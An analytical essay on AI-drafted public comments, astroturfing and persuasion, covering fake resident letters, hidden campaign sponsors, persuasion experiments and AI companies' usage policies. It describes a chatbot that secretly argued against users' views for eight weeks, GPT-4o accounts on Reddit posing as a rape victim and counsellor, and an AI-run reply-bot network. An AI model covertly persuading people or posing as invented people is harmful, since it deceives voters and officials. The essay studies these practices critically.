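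Correcting the opinion would not have been enough, because the letter also contained a false memory. A resident who is convinced by an argument about groundwater can honestly sign it, even if they would never have thought of it themselves, but signing a false memory does not make it true. The signer's agreement is therefore enough for the opinions in a letter, but any facts about the signer must also be correct. A neighbour who agrees to be described as "a retired nurse with a private well" but is neither retired nor a nurse has helped to deceive the board.

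### Willing signers and a hidden organiser

The same group had been active in Knoxville, Tennessee, where residents were objecting to Flock's licence-plate cameras. In July 2026 it texted Ashley Smith, who had never heard of it, asking her to speak up for the cameras and offering an AI-drafted email to officials. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Smith noticed she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras.

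Drafting letters for only one side is normal. Earthjustice, for example, does not write them for the gas company's supporters. But Earthjustice puts its name on its appeal, while the text to Smith revealed little about who was behind it. The campaign turned out to be a partnership between Flock and the group, which says on its website that it designed and managed the campaign independently.

A resident who liked the cameras, read the draft and sent it would have met the conditions that the sender exist and consent. The county commission could still have thought that neighbours were responding spontaneously, when the cameras' manufacturer had helped to start the campaign. Craig Aaron of Free Press, an advocacy organisation critical of Flock, told Sledge that "there are no neighbors and there are no communities". That is an overstatement if any real residents took part. The stronger complaint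 is that nobody told the commission who had recruited them. The commission voted to cancel the contract despite the campaign.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the organiser was easier to identify, but the emails still did not name it. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid a software company that sent at least 85 emails to the Bay Area Air District about its rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that, according to lobbying disclosures, the oil company Chevron, a Council member, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when it was campaigning against the rule. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for, and the payment does not show that Chevron funded the emails, some of which date from 2025. Consent is also in doubt here, since ten people named as senders told the San Francisco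 Chronicle that they had sent nothing.

Chevron's payment was on the public record, but a board member reading what looked like a resident's email had no reason to search lobbying filings. Letters should not create a false belief about something the reader is relying on. This standard is more reasonable than requiring every letter to list every backer, which would rule out a lot of honest organising, since a neighbourhood association with one generous donor does not name the donor in each letter it drafts. A board weighing 50 letters relies on its impression of who prompted them, so it should be able to see which group did. It also needs to know about a funder whose interest would change how it reads the whole campaign, such as a rival developer.

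### Form letters that no longer look alike

Identical wording serves as a crude disclosure that one author wrote for many people. In Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, says repetition exposed the fake FCC comments. But an AI model can word every letter differently, and CiviClick advertises tools for writing custom letters instead of the usual repetitive ones.

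Varied letters can be honest. Residents have different reasons for opposing a data center, and an official learns more from reading those reasons than from reading one letter 50 times. But the letters mislead if the differences come from the software instead of the residents. If 50 neighbours signed letters that an assistant had varied at random, the board would think each of them had written their own. All the signers would be real and agree with what they signed, but the letters would hide the organiser more effectively than a form letter does.

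In 2020, Kreps and her colleague Douglas Kriner tested how legislators would respond to machine-written letters. As they explain in their account for Brookings, undergraduate research assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, on these letters to write its own. They sent the human-written and machine-written letters to US state legislators and compared how often each kind received a reply.

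Legislators' response rates to letters written by GPT-3 and by students differed by 2% overall, and did not differ on three of the six issues. Kreps and Kriner concluded that legislators were potentially susceptible to misuse of the technology. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is several generations old and current models write much better. If legislators barely distinguished GPT-3's letters from a student's, they are unlikely to do better with letters from current models.

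However, a reply is only a rough measure of influence. An office may answer every email without believing any of them, and the experiment did not test whether many letters could change a vote. The human letters were also a kind of ghostwriting, since the students wrote for both sides on assignment. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of letters that did not express a constituent's own view, and legislators answered both at nearly the same rate.

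Replying to a false letter can expose it only if the reply reaches the person named on it. The North Carolina commissioners found out because their replies reached the people named. Someone who invents both a resident and an email address can receive the commissioner's reply and answer it as that resident.

### What a count of letters is worth

Officials use the number of letters as evidence of what residents think. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes that federal agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations, and that fake comments distort public opinion. County board members are even more likely to care about numbers, because they need residents' votes.

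How much a board can learn from the number of letters depends on how much more likely that number is when opposition is widespread than when it is not. In a hypothetical example, a board receives 50 letters in 60% of cases where most residents oppose a project and in 3% of cases where few do. Fifty letters are then 20 times as likely under widespread opposition, so a board that initially thought the two cases equally likely should become about 95% confident that most residents are opposed.

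Now suppose drafting becomes so easy that 50 convincing letters could come from a few people, or from none, and the 3% rises to 30%. The letters would then be only twice as likely with widespread opposition as without it, and the board's confidence should rise to about 67%. If the second figure also reached 60%, the board could learn nothing from the letters about how many people were opposed.

After such a change, the board would be overconfident if it kept reading letters in the old way, and it could vote against what most residents wanted. If it gave every letter less weight, it would give too little to those from 50 people who had each spent an evening writing.

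A letter can still inform the board in other ways. If someone points out that the proposed site floods, the board can check, however many people signed. An unreliable count of letters does much less damage when officials want arguments than when they want to know what the public prefers. Officials can also ask commenters to identify themselves. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments, and about 250 people joined its June meeting in person or online, where a crowd is harder to fake. But someone working a late shift can send an email more easily than attend a hearing, so a board that relied on attendance would hear from a narrower group.

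### The 50 letters again

The request as written doesn't identify any residents, so an assistant that followed it literally would have to invent residents' circumstances and vary the prose to make them look independent.

An assistant could instead write one letter with blanks for each neighbour's name, street and reasons, and a line naming the group that organised the campaign. Residents could choose whether to sign it. The board would know it was a form letter and could decide how much weight to give the signatures. A single letter with 50 signatures would serve the same purpose.

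If the organiser wants 50 different letters, the differences should come from the neighbours. The organiser could paste in a few lines of notes from each neighbour, such as one person's worry about a well and another's about traffic near the school. The assistant could then turn each set of notes into a letter for that person to read, correct and sign, which is ordinary ghostwriting. Each letter would still need a line naming the group, because otherwise the board couldn't tell that the letters came from one campaign.

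None of this stops a dishonest requester. The consultancy could delete the line about the organiser, and the foreign operator could fill in the blanks from a voter file or write the neighbours' notes itself. The assistant would have drafted an honest letter that someone else made false. That is better than inventing the residents itself, but the difference may matter little to the board. The organiser loses very little, since the neighbours would otherwise have had to strike out 50 invented biographies before signing.

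## Whether scale and targeting make persuasion illegitimate

Suppose the organiser gives up on the 50 letters and writes to voters instead. An assistant uses a voter file and notes about who has complained of traffic or worries about a well to draft a different message for each of the county's 20,000 households. Every message names the group that sent it, and every claim in it is true. Recipients would not be wrong about who is speaking, who is paying or how many residents agree. Some might still feel that something about the campaign was improper.

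A critic could argue that using a machine to write to every household distorts public decisions, and is therefore illegitimate even when the messages are open and truthful. On this view, the machine changes more minds than a campaign could by hand, and the advantage goes to whoever has the most money or the most data about voters. Its output also takes attention away from residents who wrote for themselves.

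Neither scale nor targeting is enough to condemn a campaign. Campaigns have always tried to reach more people than they could meet. Anyone who accepts a leaflet drop to 20,000 households has accepted scale, and anyone who accepts sending a flyer about school funding only to parents has accepted targeting. AI may still make a difference because, unlike a leaflet, it can respond to readers' objections and rewrite the message for each of them.

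The critic's argument also has a gap. Good reasons change more minds than bad ones, and nobody considers that a fault. Persuasion is objectionable only if it uses improper means, such as falsehood, or is so one-sided that people never hear the other side.

### How far AI models change minds

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) listed among the unknowns about AI-written propaganda whether models would learn to write long persuasive arguments and whether propagandists would do better to build their own models. Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that articles written by GPT-3 could persuade American readers of claims made in foreign propaganda. With some human editing, the articles could be as persuasive as the original propaganda.

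Later experiments mostly tested conversations. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The most advanced models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

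Written messages like the organiser's were less persuasive than conversations. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the texts alone moved people by roughly seven points. That is still a large effect for a text that takes a minute to read, though the readers were paid survey participants.

In a paper that *Nature* published the same month, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that supported one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential race or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

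By 2026, AI models were more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but the AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. The models also moved opinion 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 15p more after talking with an AI model than after talking with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

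The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wanted the larger initial effect would have to talk to people shortly before they voted.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting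 supporters to act is ordinary political organising, and it does not seem improper just because an AI does it well.

### Facts and accuracy

The critic's claim that AI persuades more is therefore well supported, at least when people are paid for their attention. Whether that is objectionable depends partly on how the models persuade, and in these experiments they changed opinions mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 study, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling helped less, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

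The contest with the debaters also supports this. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that beat them. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) quotes Lin and colleagues, who similarly attribute the persuasion to models "politely providing relevant facts and evidence" and not to psychological manipulation.

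However, Hackenburg and colleagues rated only 81% of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, training and instructions estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

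The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce more and more facts may run out of accurate ones. In the 2026 study, whether listeners suspected lying had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

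A false claim is as wrong in one leaflet as in 20,000 messages, so this objection is to inaccuracy rather than scale. But scale makes false claims harder to correct. The organiser can check a leaflet's six claims in an evening, and the developer can answer them in the local paper, but neither can read 20,000 different messages. The organiser could reduce the problem by first checking a list of facts and telling the assistant to use only those. Publishing all the messages would let opponents search them and reply.

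### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Unlike ordinary voters, the people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine for pay. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one voter in 50 would sit through it, the average effect across all voters is 0.2 points.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured this difference within a single group of people. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI model openly tried to change their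 minds.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the effect of the quiet persuasion would be about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation would be about 21 points.

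The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The argument also had little effect on the users who did see it, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it.

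This experiment imitated a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot, which differs from a campaign that asks an assistant for text. It is relevant here because it separates how persuasive a model is from how often people engage with its arguments. It probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, since the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. A less restrained chatbot might have shifted opinions more, but its attempts to persuade would also have been easier to notice.

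Ordinary election advertising has shown the same limit. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, cite an analysis by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, and the average effect in nine further experiments was also zero. In another study, which is about as close as anyone has come to testing scale by itself, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The campaign had only small effects on turnout.

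Simon and Altay also concluded that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, although commentators had predicted an AI-driven disaster. That is somewhat reassuring, but AI's effect on a whole election is hard to measure, and the models have improved a lot since. Their report came out in July 2025, before AI models had outperformed debaters and canvassers, and its doubts about how persuasive the models are now look less convincing. Its argument about attention remains more convincing, because even a more persuasive message has to reach readers. DiResta still considered the effect of foreign campaigns an open question in October 2026.

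Olejnik disagrees, arguing that scale itself is the danger. A campaign can now run around the clock from a laptop, adapt to each person as it goes, and leave no clear trail back to its owner. But running all night does not give voters more time to listen, and the missing trail is a form of concealment. Without that concealment, the campaign would be similar to a human canvasser who never gets tired.

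Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. One of the exceptions Linch discusses is a trial in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The accounts did better than about 98% of users at changing minds, but attention was easy to get there. The accounts also posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, a deception that was wrong regardless of its scale.

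### Money and data

Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $100,000 could therefore persuade roughly 1,300 to 2,100 voters instead of 1,000. If the cost per voter stays constant, a campaign with ten times the budget will persuade ten times as many voters by either method, so AI makes persuasion cheaper for both sides but leaves the richer side with about the same advantage.

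Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with rivals who can afford professional persuaders. They think the opposite is also possible, since rich organisations may get the best models and use them more. In their 2025 study, a small open model became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o after the researchers added a program that picked its most promising replies. This suggests that both neighbourhood associations and propagandists could have their own persuasive models, which partly answers the question from 2023.

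The companies that supply the models could also gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. An assistant that wrote messages against the data center but refused to write them in favour would create the imbalance that worries the critic.

Knowing about the reader in advance makes a model only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. These figures measure only the effect of having information in advance, because a model can also adapt to what someone says during a conversation.

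A file on the reader might be more useful in a letter, where the reader cannot talk back. But Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. Velez and colleagues, however, mention an experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which only targeted messages clearly shifted an attitude related to immigration. Targeting may therefore matter more on some issues than on others.

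Data can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, which the personalisation experiments did not test. If AI conversations mostly get existing supporters to act, as the petition experiments suggest, a list of supporters is useful. Simon and Altay point out that major parties can combine state records with purchased data, while smaller parties often cannot afford to. The critic is therefore right that data favours the better-funded side, though this was already true when canvassers used clipboards.

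Tailoring does make one kind of dishonesty easier. The organiser could tell farmers that the group wants the site to stay farmland and tell union members that it wants a factory there. Even if every message named the group and was accurate about the data center, at least one set of readers would be misled about what the group wants. The farmers and union members would soon discover the contradiction if both claims appeared in a leaflet, but they may never discover it across 20,000 private messages. The contradictory claims are what deceive people, and the targeting keeps them from noticing.

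### Crowding out other voices

A voter who gets too many political messages can throw them away. Simon and Altay doubt that AI-generated content will drown out reliable news, because most people rely on a few sources they trust, and the internet already holds more poor content than anyone reads. They make an exception for subjects with little information, where new material has less competition. The rezoning of a rural site may well be such a subject. If the county has lost its newspaper, 20,000 messages from one group could be most of what voters read about the data center. The other side would then have good reason to reply, or the county to publish its own account, but the volume would not make the messages dishonest.

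The complaint is stronger where somebody has to read every message. Several thousand emails would swamp a county clerk and could delay the ones residents wrote themselves. Few people would call it illegitimate if several thousand residents swamped the clerk because each had something to say, but it would be wrong for a few people to take up as much of the clerk's time as several thousand. The 20,000 messages to voters do not do this, since they come openly from one group and nobody will count them as 20,000 opinions.

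Space is similarly limited in the replies beneath a popular social media post. Readers see only a few replies and may take them as a sample of what people think.

### The accounts that Alethea found

*PromptPasta* (2025), a report by Alethea, which sells software for detecting online manipulation, describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that posted almost nothing except replies to media outlets and influencers, often within 5 to 15 minutes of the original post. Most of the replies supported the second Trump administration. Many praised the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, as "honest" and "transparent", in sentences that differed slightly between accounts. Some replies began with phrases such as "As a conservative" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican".

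Alethea concluded that an AI model had written the replies. One account had posted what looked like a model's error message, and the company got the same wording from Google's Gemini, though it did not consider this conclusive. Alethea could not identify who ran the network and did not link it to a foreign government. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

The network averaged only 390 posts a day, about one per account, which is less than many real people post. The individual replies could have come from real supporters, since plenty of Americans sincerely admired the press secretary. The accounts themselves were better evidence that the network was fake. Most of them were opened in batches on a few days. They used stolen or shared profile pictures and posted mainly on weekdays during business hours.

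As with the 50 letters, varied wording hid the accounts' common source. Software could have matched identical posts, but Alethea says the small differences in wording made the wider network harder to detect, and that its own software relied mainly on the accounts' attributes and posting behaviour.

Suppose instead that a single account had posted the same 390 replies a day under a political group's name, with a note that an AI model wrote them. The replies would have been tiresome, and X might have treated them as spam, but readers would have known they came from one group and could have ignored them. The real network did wrong by making one source look like hundreds of unconnected Americans. It would have been just as deceptive if people had typed every reply by hand, although paying them would have cost more.

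The accounts sometimes disagreed. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some defended the decision and others attacked it. One account had praised the attorney general, Pam Bondi, in May and was alleging a cover-up by July. Alethea thinks the model's output followed popular opinion because nobody was supervising the model closely. The disagreement might have made the accounts look more independent than a disciplined campaign would have.

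### When scale and targeting are evidence

A large number of messages and a list of recipients show that someone wants to reach many people and has the means to do it. That is true of the organiser, the consultancy, the foreign operator and every serious election campaign. A company may still have practical reasons to restrict scale or targeting, since both are easier to see than concealment. OpenAI, for example, bans scaled campaign messaging, and Anthropic has changed its rule on targeting.

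Scale is evidence of deception when the messages only work if readers misunderstand where they came from. The organiser's 20,000 messages can succeed even if every voter knows that one group sent them all, but 400 replies that each seem to come from a different stranger become much less persuasive once readers learn that they have a single source. The number of voices can also be suspicious relative to the sender's size. For example, a neighbourhood association with 40 members has no obvious honest use for 400 first-person testimonials.

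The same is true of variation. A campaign might ask for 30 versions of an advertisement and run them all under its own name to find out which one people respond to. It has no reason to care whether two versions share a phrase. Someone who wants 30 comments with no phrase in common, each from a different "resident", probably expects readers or software to compare them.

Targeting is weaker evidence because most of its uses are innocent. It becomes stronger evidence when the messages to different groups make promises that cannot all be kept, or when the requester wants to find people who are frightened or in debt and exploit that.

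Some of these signs appear in the request itself, because the user normally has to tell the assistant whose voice to write in. "Write to 20,000 households on behalf of our group" and "write as 400 different residents" both involve writing at scale, but only the second requires the assistant to invent the speakers.

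## What AI companies permit and forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid covert influence in their usage policies, but they differ on open campaigning. OpenAI bars everyone from using its models to produce campaign messages at scale, even honest ones. Anthropic used to have an even broader ban, but it now allows open campaigning and focuses its restrictions on deception.

If the county put the data center to a public vote and the organiser sent households 20,000 accurate messages, each naming the group, this would break OpenAI's rules but probably comply with Anthropic's.

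### What OpenAI counts as campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning narrowly, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. Without this definition, the policy would seem to stop a candidate from getting help with a speech.

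A campaign may ask ChatGPT to draft a speech, script or talking points for a person to deliver. It may also use ChatGPT to suggest slogans, summarise polls, write internal memos and analyse data for its budget. It may not use ChatGPT to create campaign emails, texts, posts or comments at scale, or to decide which voters get which messages. These limits apply to volunteers as well as official campaigns.

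OpenAI forbids messages tailored to individuals or groups "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The organiser would break this rule even after reading all 20,000 messages and correcting every mistake. Human review is a good safeguard against errors, but OpenAI seems to be concerned about volume, which is limited for speeches because a person has to deliver each one.

OpenAI also bars campaigns from building chatbots that talk to voters, donors or the media. Conversation was the most persuasive use of AI in the experiments.

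The help page gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". One post for a supporter's own account is probably fine, since OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists "everyday writing" among the things campaigns may do. A form letter about a ballot measure is harder to classify, because thousands of people may send the same text. OpenAI suggests campaigns ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. It also forbids connecting campaign content to outside distribution tools, so loading the letter into a site like Action Network would probably break the rules.

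The 50 letters to the county board are not campaigning under this definition, because a board's vote on rezoning involves no candidate, party or ballot measure. They might be lobbying, which OpenAI bars but does not define on the help page. If lobbying means any attempt to influence an official, residents could not ask ChatGPT for help with a letter about a pothole. If it means being paid to influence officials, which is closer to how US lobbying laws use the word, the rule would apply to the consultancy but not the organiser. The second reading is more sensible, but the organiser could not be sure that OpenAI intends it.

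### Why OpenAI keeps the ban

In February 2021, before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tweet and Instagram generators, according to its policy changelog. By 2023 it had banned political campaigning and lobbying. Futurism's *This is what it took?* describes an incident that year in which OpenAI objected to how another company was advertising OpenAI's technology for political use. According to the news site Semafor, this was the first known case of its kind.

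At first, OpenAI did not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying. It said it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" and would keep the ban until it knew more. The Mozilla Foundation, which quotes this statement, found the ban easy to get around.

Researchers have since largely answered that question, finding that personalisation adds little to persuasion. If personalisation had been OpenAI's only worry, the company could have relaxed its ban on tailored messages and kept its ban on chatbots.

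OpenAI now gives a different reason for the ban. It wants the public, civil society and governments to have "more time to adapt to AI", and says it will keep the ban while these groups, along with campaigns and companies, develop norms for AI in politics. It also refuses to run political advertisements in ChatGPT for the same election cycle.

This argument has some merit. The Southern California air agency was still considering a secure portal for comments a year after the suspect emails arrived, and a small county will probably take longer. But OpenAI has named no date or condition for ending the ban, so it is unclear what would count as having adapted. The ban also delays only campaigns that obey it, since others can use a different company's model or run their own. There is a separate dispute over whether the ban restricts too much political speech in the meantime.

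### How Anthropic's rules changed

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on June 6, 2024 forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". The words "issue or position" made this much broader than OpenAI's present ban, which covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. Anthropic also banned lobbying and, unlike OpenAI, described what that included, such as communicating directly with officials to sway opinion on specific policies. A resident who asked for help with one honest letter against the data center would have broken both rules.

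In August 2025, Anthropic explained that it had broadly banned political content because nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes. It still took that risk seriously, but after users complained, it revised its usage policy to allow political writing from that September. The revised policy barred uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters.

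The 2025 rules forbade users from creating political movements that misrepresented their source, scale or nature. They also forbade lobbying with fabricated information, which implied that users could now lobby with accurate information. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the rule on targeting, which forbade "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The organiser could have asked for a letter to the board, but not for 20,000 messages based on a voter file and tailored to individual households.

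Anthropic described what it prohibited in 2025 as "misleading or invasive". The word "invasive" suggests that its objection to targeting was more about privacy than deception. That would explain why the rule applied even to a campaign that told every voter the truth.

The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, without the ban on targeting. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents this as refocusing the section on elections. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, says the section now focuses on deceiving voters and disrupting elections. Dropping the ban is consistent with the evidence on tailoring. Anthropic still restricts some invasive uses of data through separate rules that forbid users to gather private information without permission or to infer people's political opinions from biometric data.

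Anthropic's other main change was a new section on deceptive campaigns. It said it added the section because it had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already prohibited this, but they were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers commercial as well as political deception, so the same rule now applies to inventing fake customers and fake voters.

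Anthropic removed another safeguard at the same time. Until November, it classed automatically generating and publishing content as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. Rijo points out that this category is gone. A group may now have Claude write and publish a local news site without an editor, as long as the site is accurate and honest about who runs it.

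### What Anthropic forbids now

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits every way the 50 letters could mislead the board about their origin. Users may not invent people or organisations to mislead an audience about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". They also may not hide who sponsored a message, or hide a common source by spreading content through outlets or accounts that look independent.

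The rule on sponsorship is the most useful of these against the consultancy, whose signers may all be real people. It forbids users to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of anything meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers, so it covers much more than elections. An academic would seem to break it too by leaving a developer's funding out of an opinion article at the developer's request.

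The word "intentionally" protects an organiser who doesn't think to list a donor in every letter. But it also leaves a gap when a consultancy's client works through two intermediaries, because the employee typing the request may not know who is paying and so cannot intentionally conceal it.

Anthropic also forbids users from building tools for fake grassroots campaigns or networks of false accounts, and from selling such campaigns as a service. The builders of the Malaysian election-manipulation platform would break these rules by creating it, even before any fake account posted. Another new rule forbids publishing websites that pretend to confirm each other's claims so that search engines or AI systems will repeat those claims.

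Some of the rules could also affect honest campaigns. Anthropic bars users from generating false or misleading political information, and does not limit the ban to deliberate falsehoods. If the organiser's 20,000 messages contained errors as often as the AI models' output did in the 2025 persuasion experiments, they would break the rule thousands of times, even if nobody meant to deceive.

Users also may not send automated messages to voters or officials at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". It is unclear whether simply not mentioning AI counts as concealment. If it does, the organiser has to say in the messages that an AI model drafted them. Otherwise, the rule mainly applies to bots that pose as people. The second reading fits better with the norms for other political ghostwriting, since nobody expects a governor to name the speechwriter.

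OpenAI forbids campaign chatbots, but Anthropic allows them as long as they disclose that they are AI systems, which it requires of any chatbot that deals with the public. Users are also responsible for what their agents do, such as filling in a county's comment form 50 times, even if, as Cornelißen notes, the agent acted on its own.

In its election tests, Anthropic counts "creating campaign content" as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfill. But under OpenAI's rules, whether the request is allowed would depend on how much content the user wanted.

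Both companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may let specific partners do things it otherwise prohibits. Neither company presents these exceptions as permission for covert influence. But what the contracts allow matters because governments run covert campaigns too, as the network linked to the French military showed.

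### Google, Meta, xAI and Moonshot

Google's policy for its generative AI products, as revised in December 2024, had no general ban on campaigning. It prohibited impersonating someone to deceive, making misleading claims about democratic processes and passing off AI-generated content as entirely human work. It also prohibited "other deceptive actions", a phrase broad enough to include the foreign operator's letters and perhaps the consultancy's.

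Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under terms that prohibited users from creating disinformation, impersonating people without consent, presenting the model's output as human-generated or producing fake online engagement. The terms did not mention hidden sponsors. They were also hard to enforce, because anyone could download the models and run them where Meta couldn't see the prompts.

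In January 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, set looser rules, telling users to obey the law, avoid harming people and "be a good human". These rules give little guidance on a consultancy whose secrecy may be legal.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under a licence that contained no terms on political use. Its main special condition required very large commercial products to display the model's name. A foreign operator running the model on its own machines would still have been subject to the law, but not to any usage rule from Moonshot.

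### What the companies tell their models

Usage policies are written for customers, while OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are written mainly for the models and more directly determine how they respond to requests. A model can follow its own guidelines in writing a text that the customer then uses in a way the usage policy forbids.

In February 2025, the Model Spec barred models from helping to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, but allowed them to write persuasive political content for a broad audience. A model could write an essay against data centers, for example, but not a message designed to exploit the fears of one group of voters. The Model Spec also counted acting for an inauthentic social media account as manipulation.

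The October 2025 version of the Model Spec opens with principles that OpenAI says it will uphold in every deployment. One rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", among other things. This principle covers scaled messages only when they involve manipulation or exclusion, whereas the usage policy bars scaled campaign messages even when they are honest. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the main changes, which concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, and does not mention political content.

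Other parts of the Model Spec may matter more for the 50 letters. OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would otherwise have helped with the same request. When the purpose is unclear and nothing else forbids the request, a model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

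Together, these instructions favour the organiser, who would get help with a letter to an elected board without having to justify it. They also favour a consultancy that doesn't disclose its client. Even if the consultancy said it was keeping the client secret, a model might not treat that as illicit. New York's attorney general, after all, concluded that the broadband companies behind the fake net neutrality comments had broken no state law.

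OpenAI explains in the Model Spec that many breaches of its usage policies are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they concern how people use content after the model has written it. It deals with these breaches mainly "at a system level", meaning through measures such as monitoring accounts.

Claude's constitution has no comparable list of political tasks. It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should not volunteer its opinions on contested political questions, but it should be willing to make the strongest case for a view it does not hold, in terms that the view's supporters would recognise.

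In the data center example, this means Claude should write as good a letter for the developer as for the residents, which would keep Anthropic from tilting the debate. But an even-handed model can still help covert campaigns on both sides.

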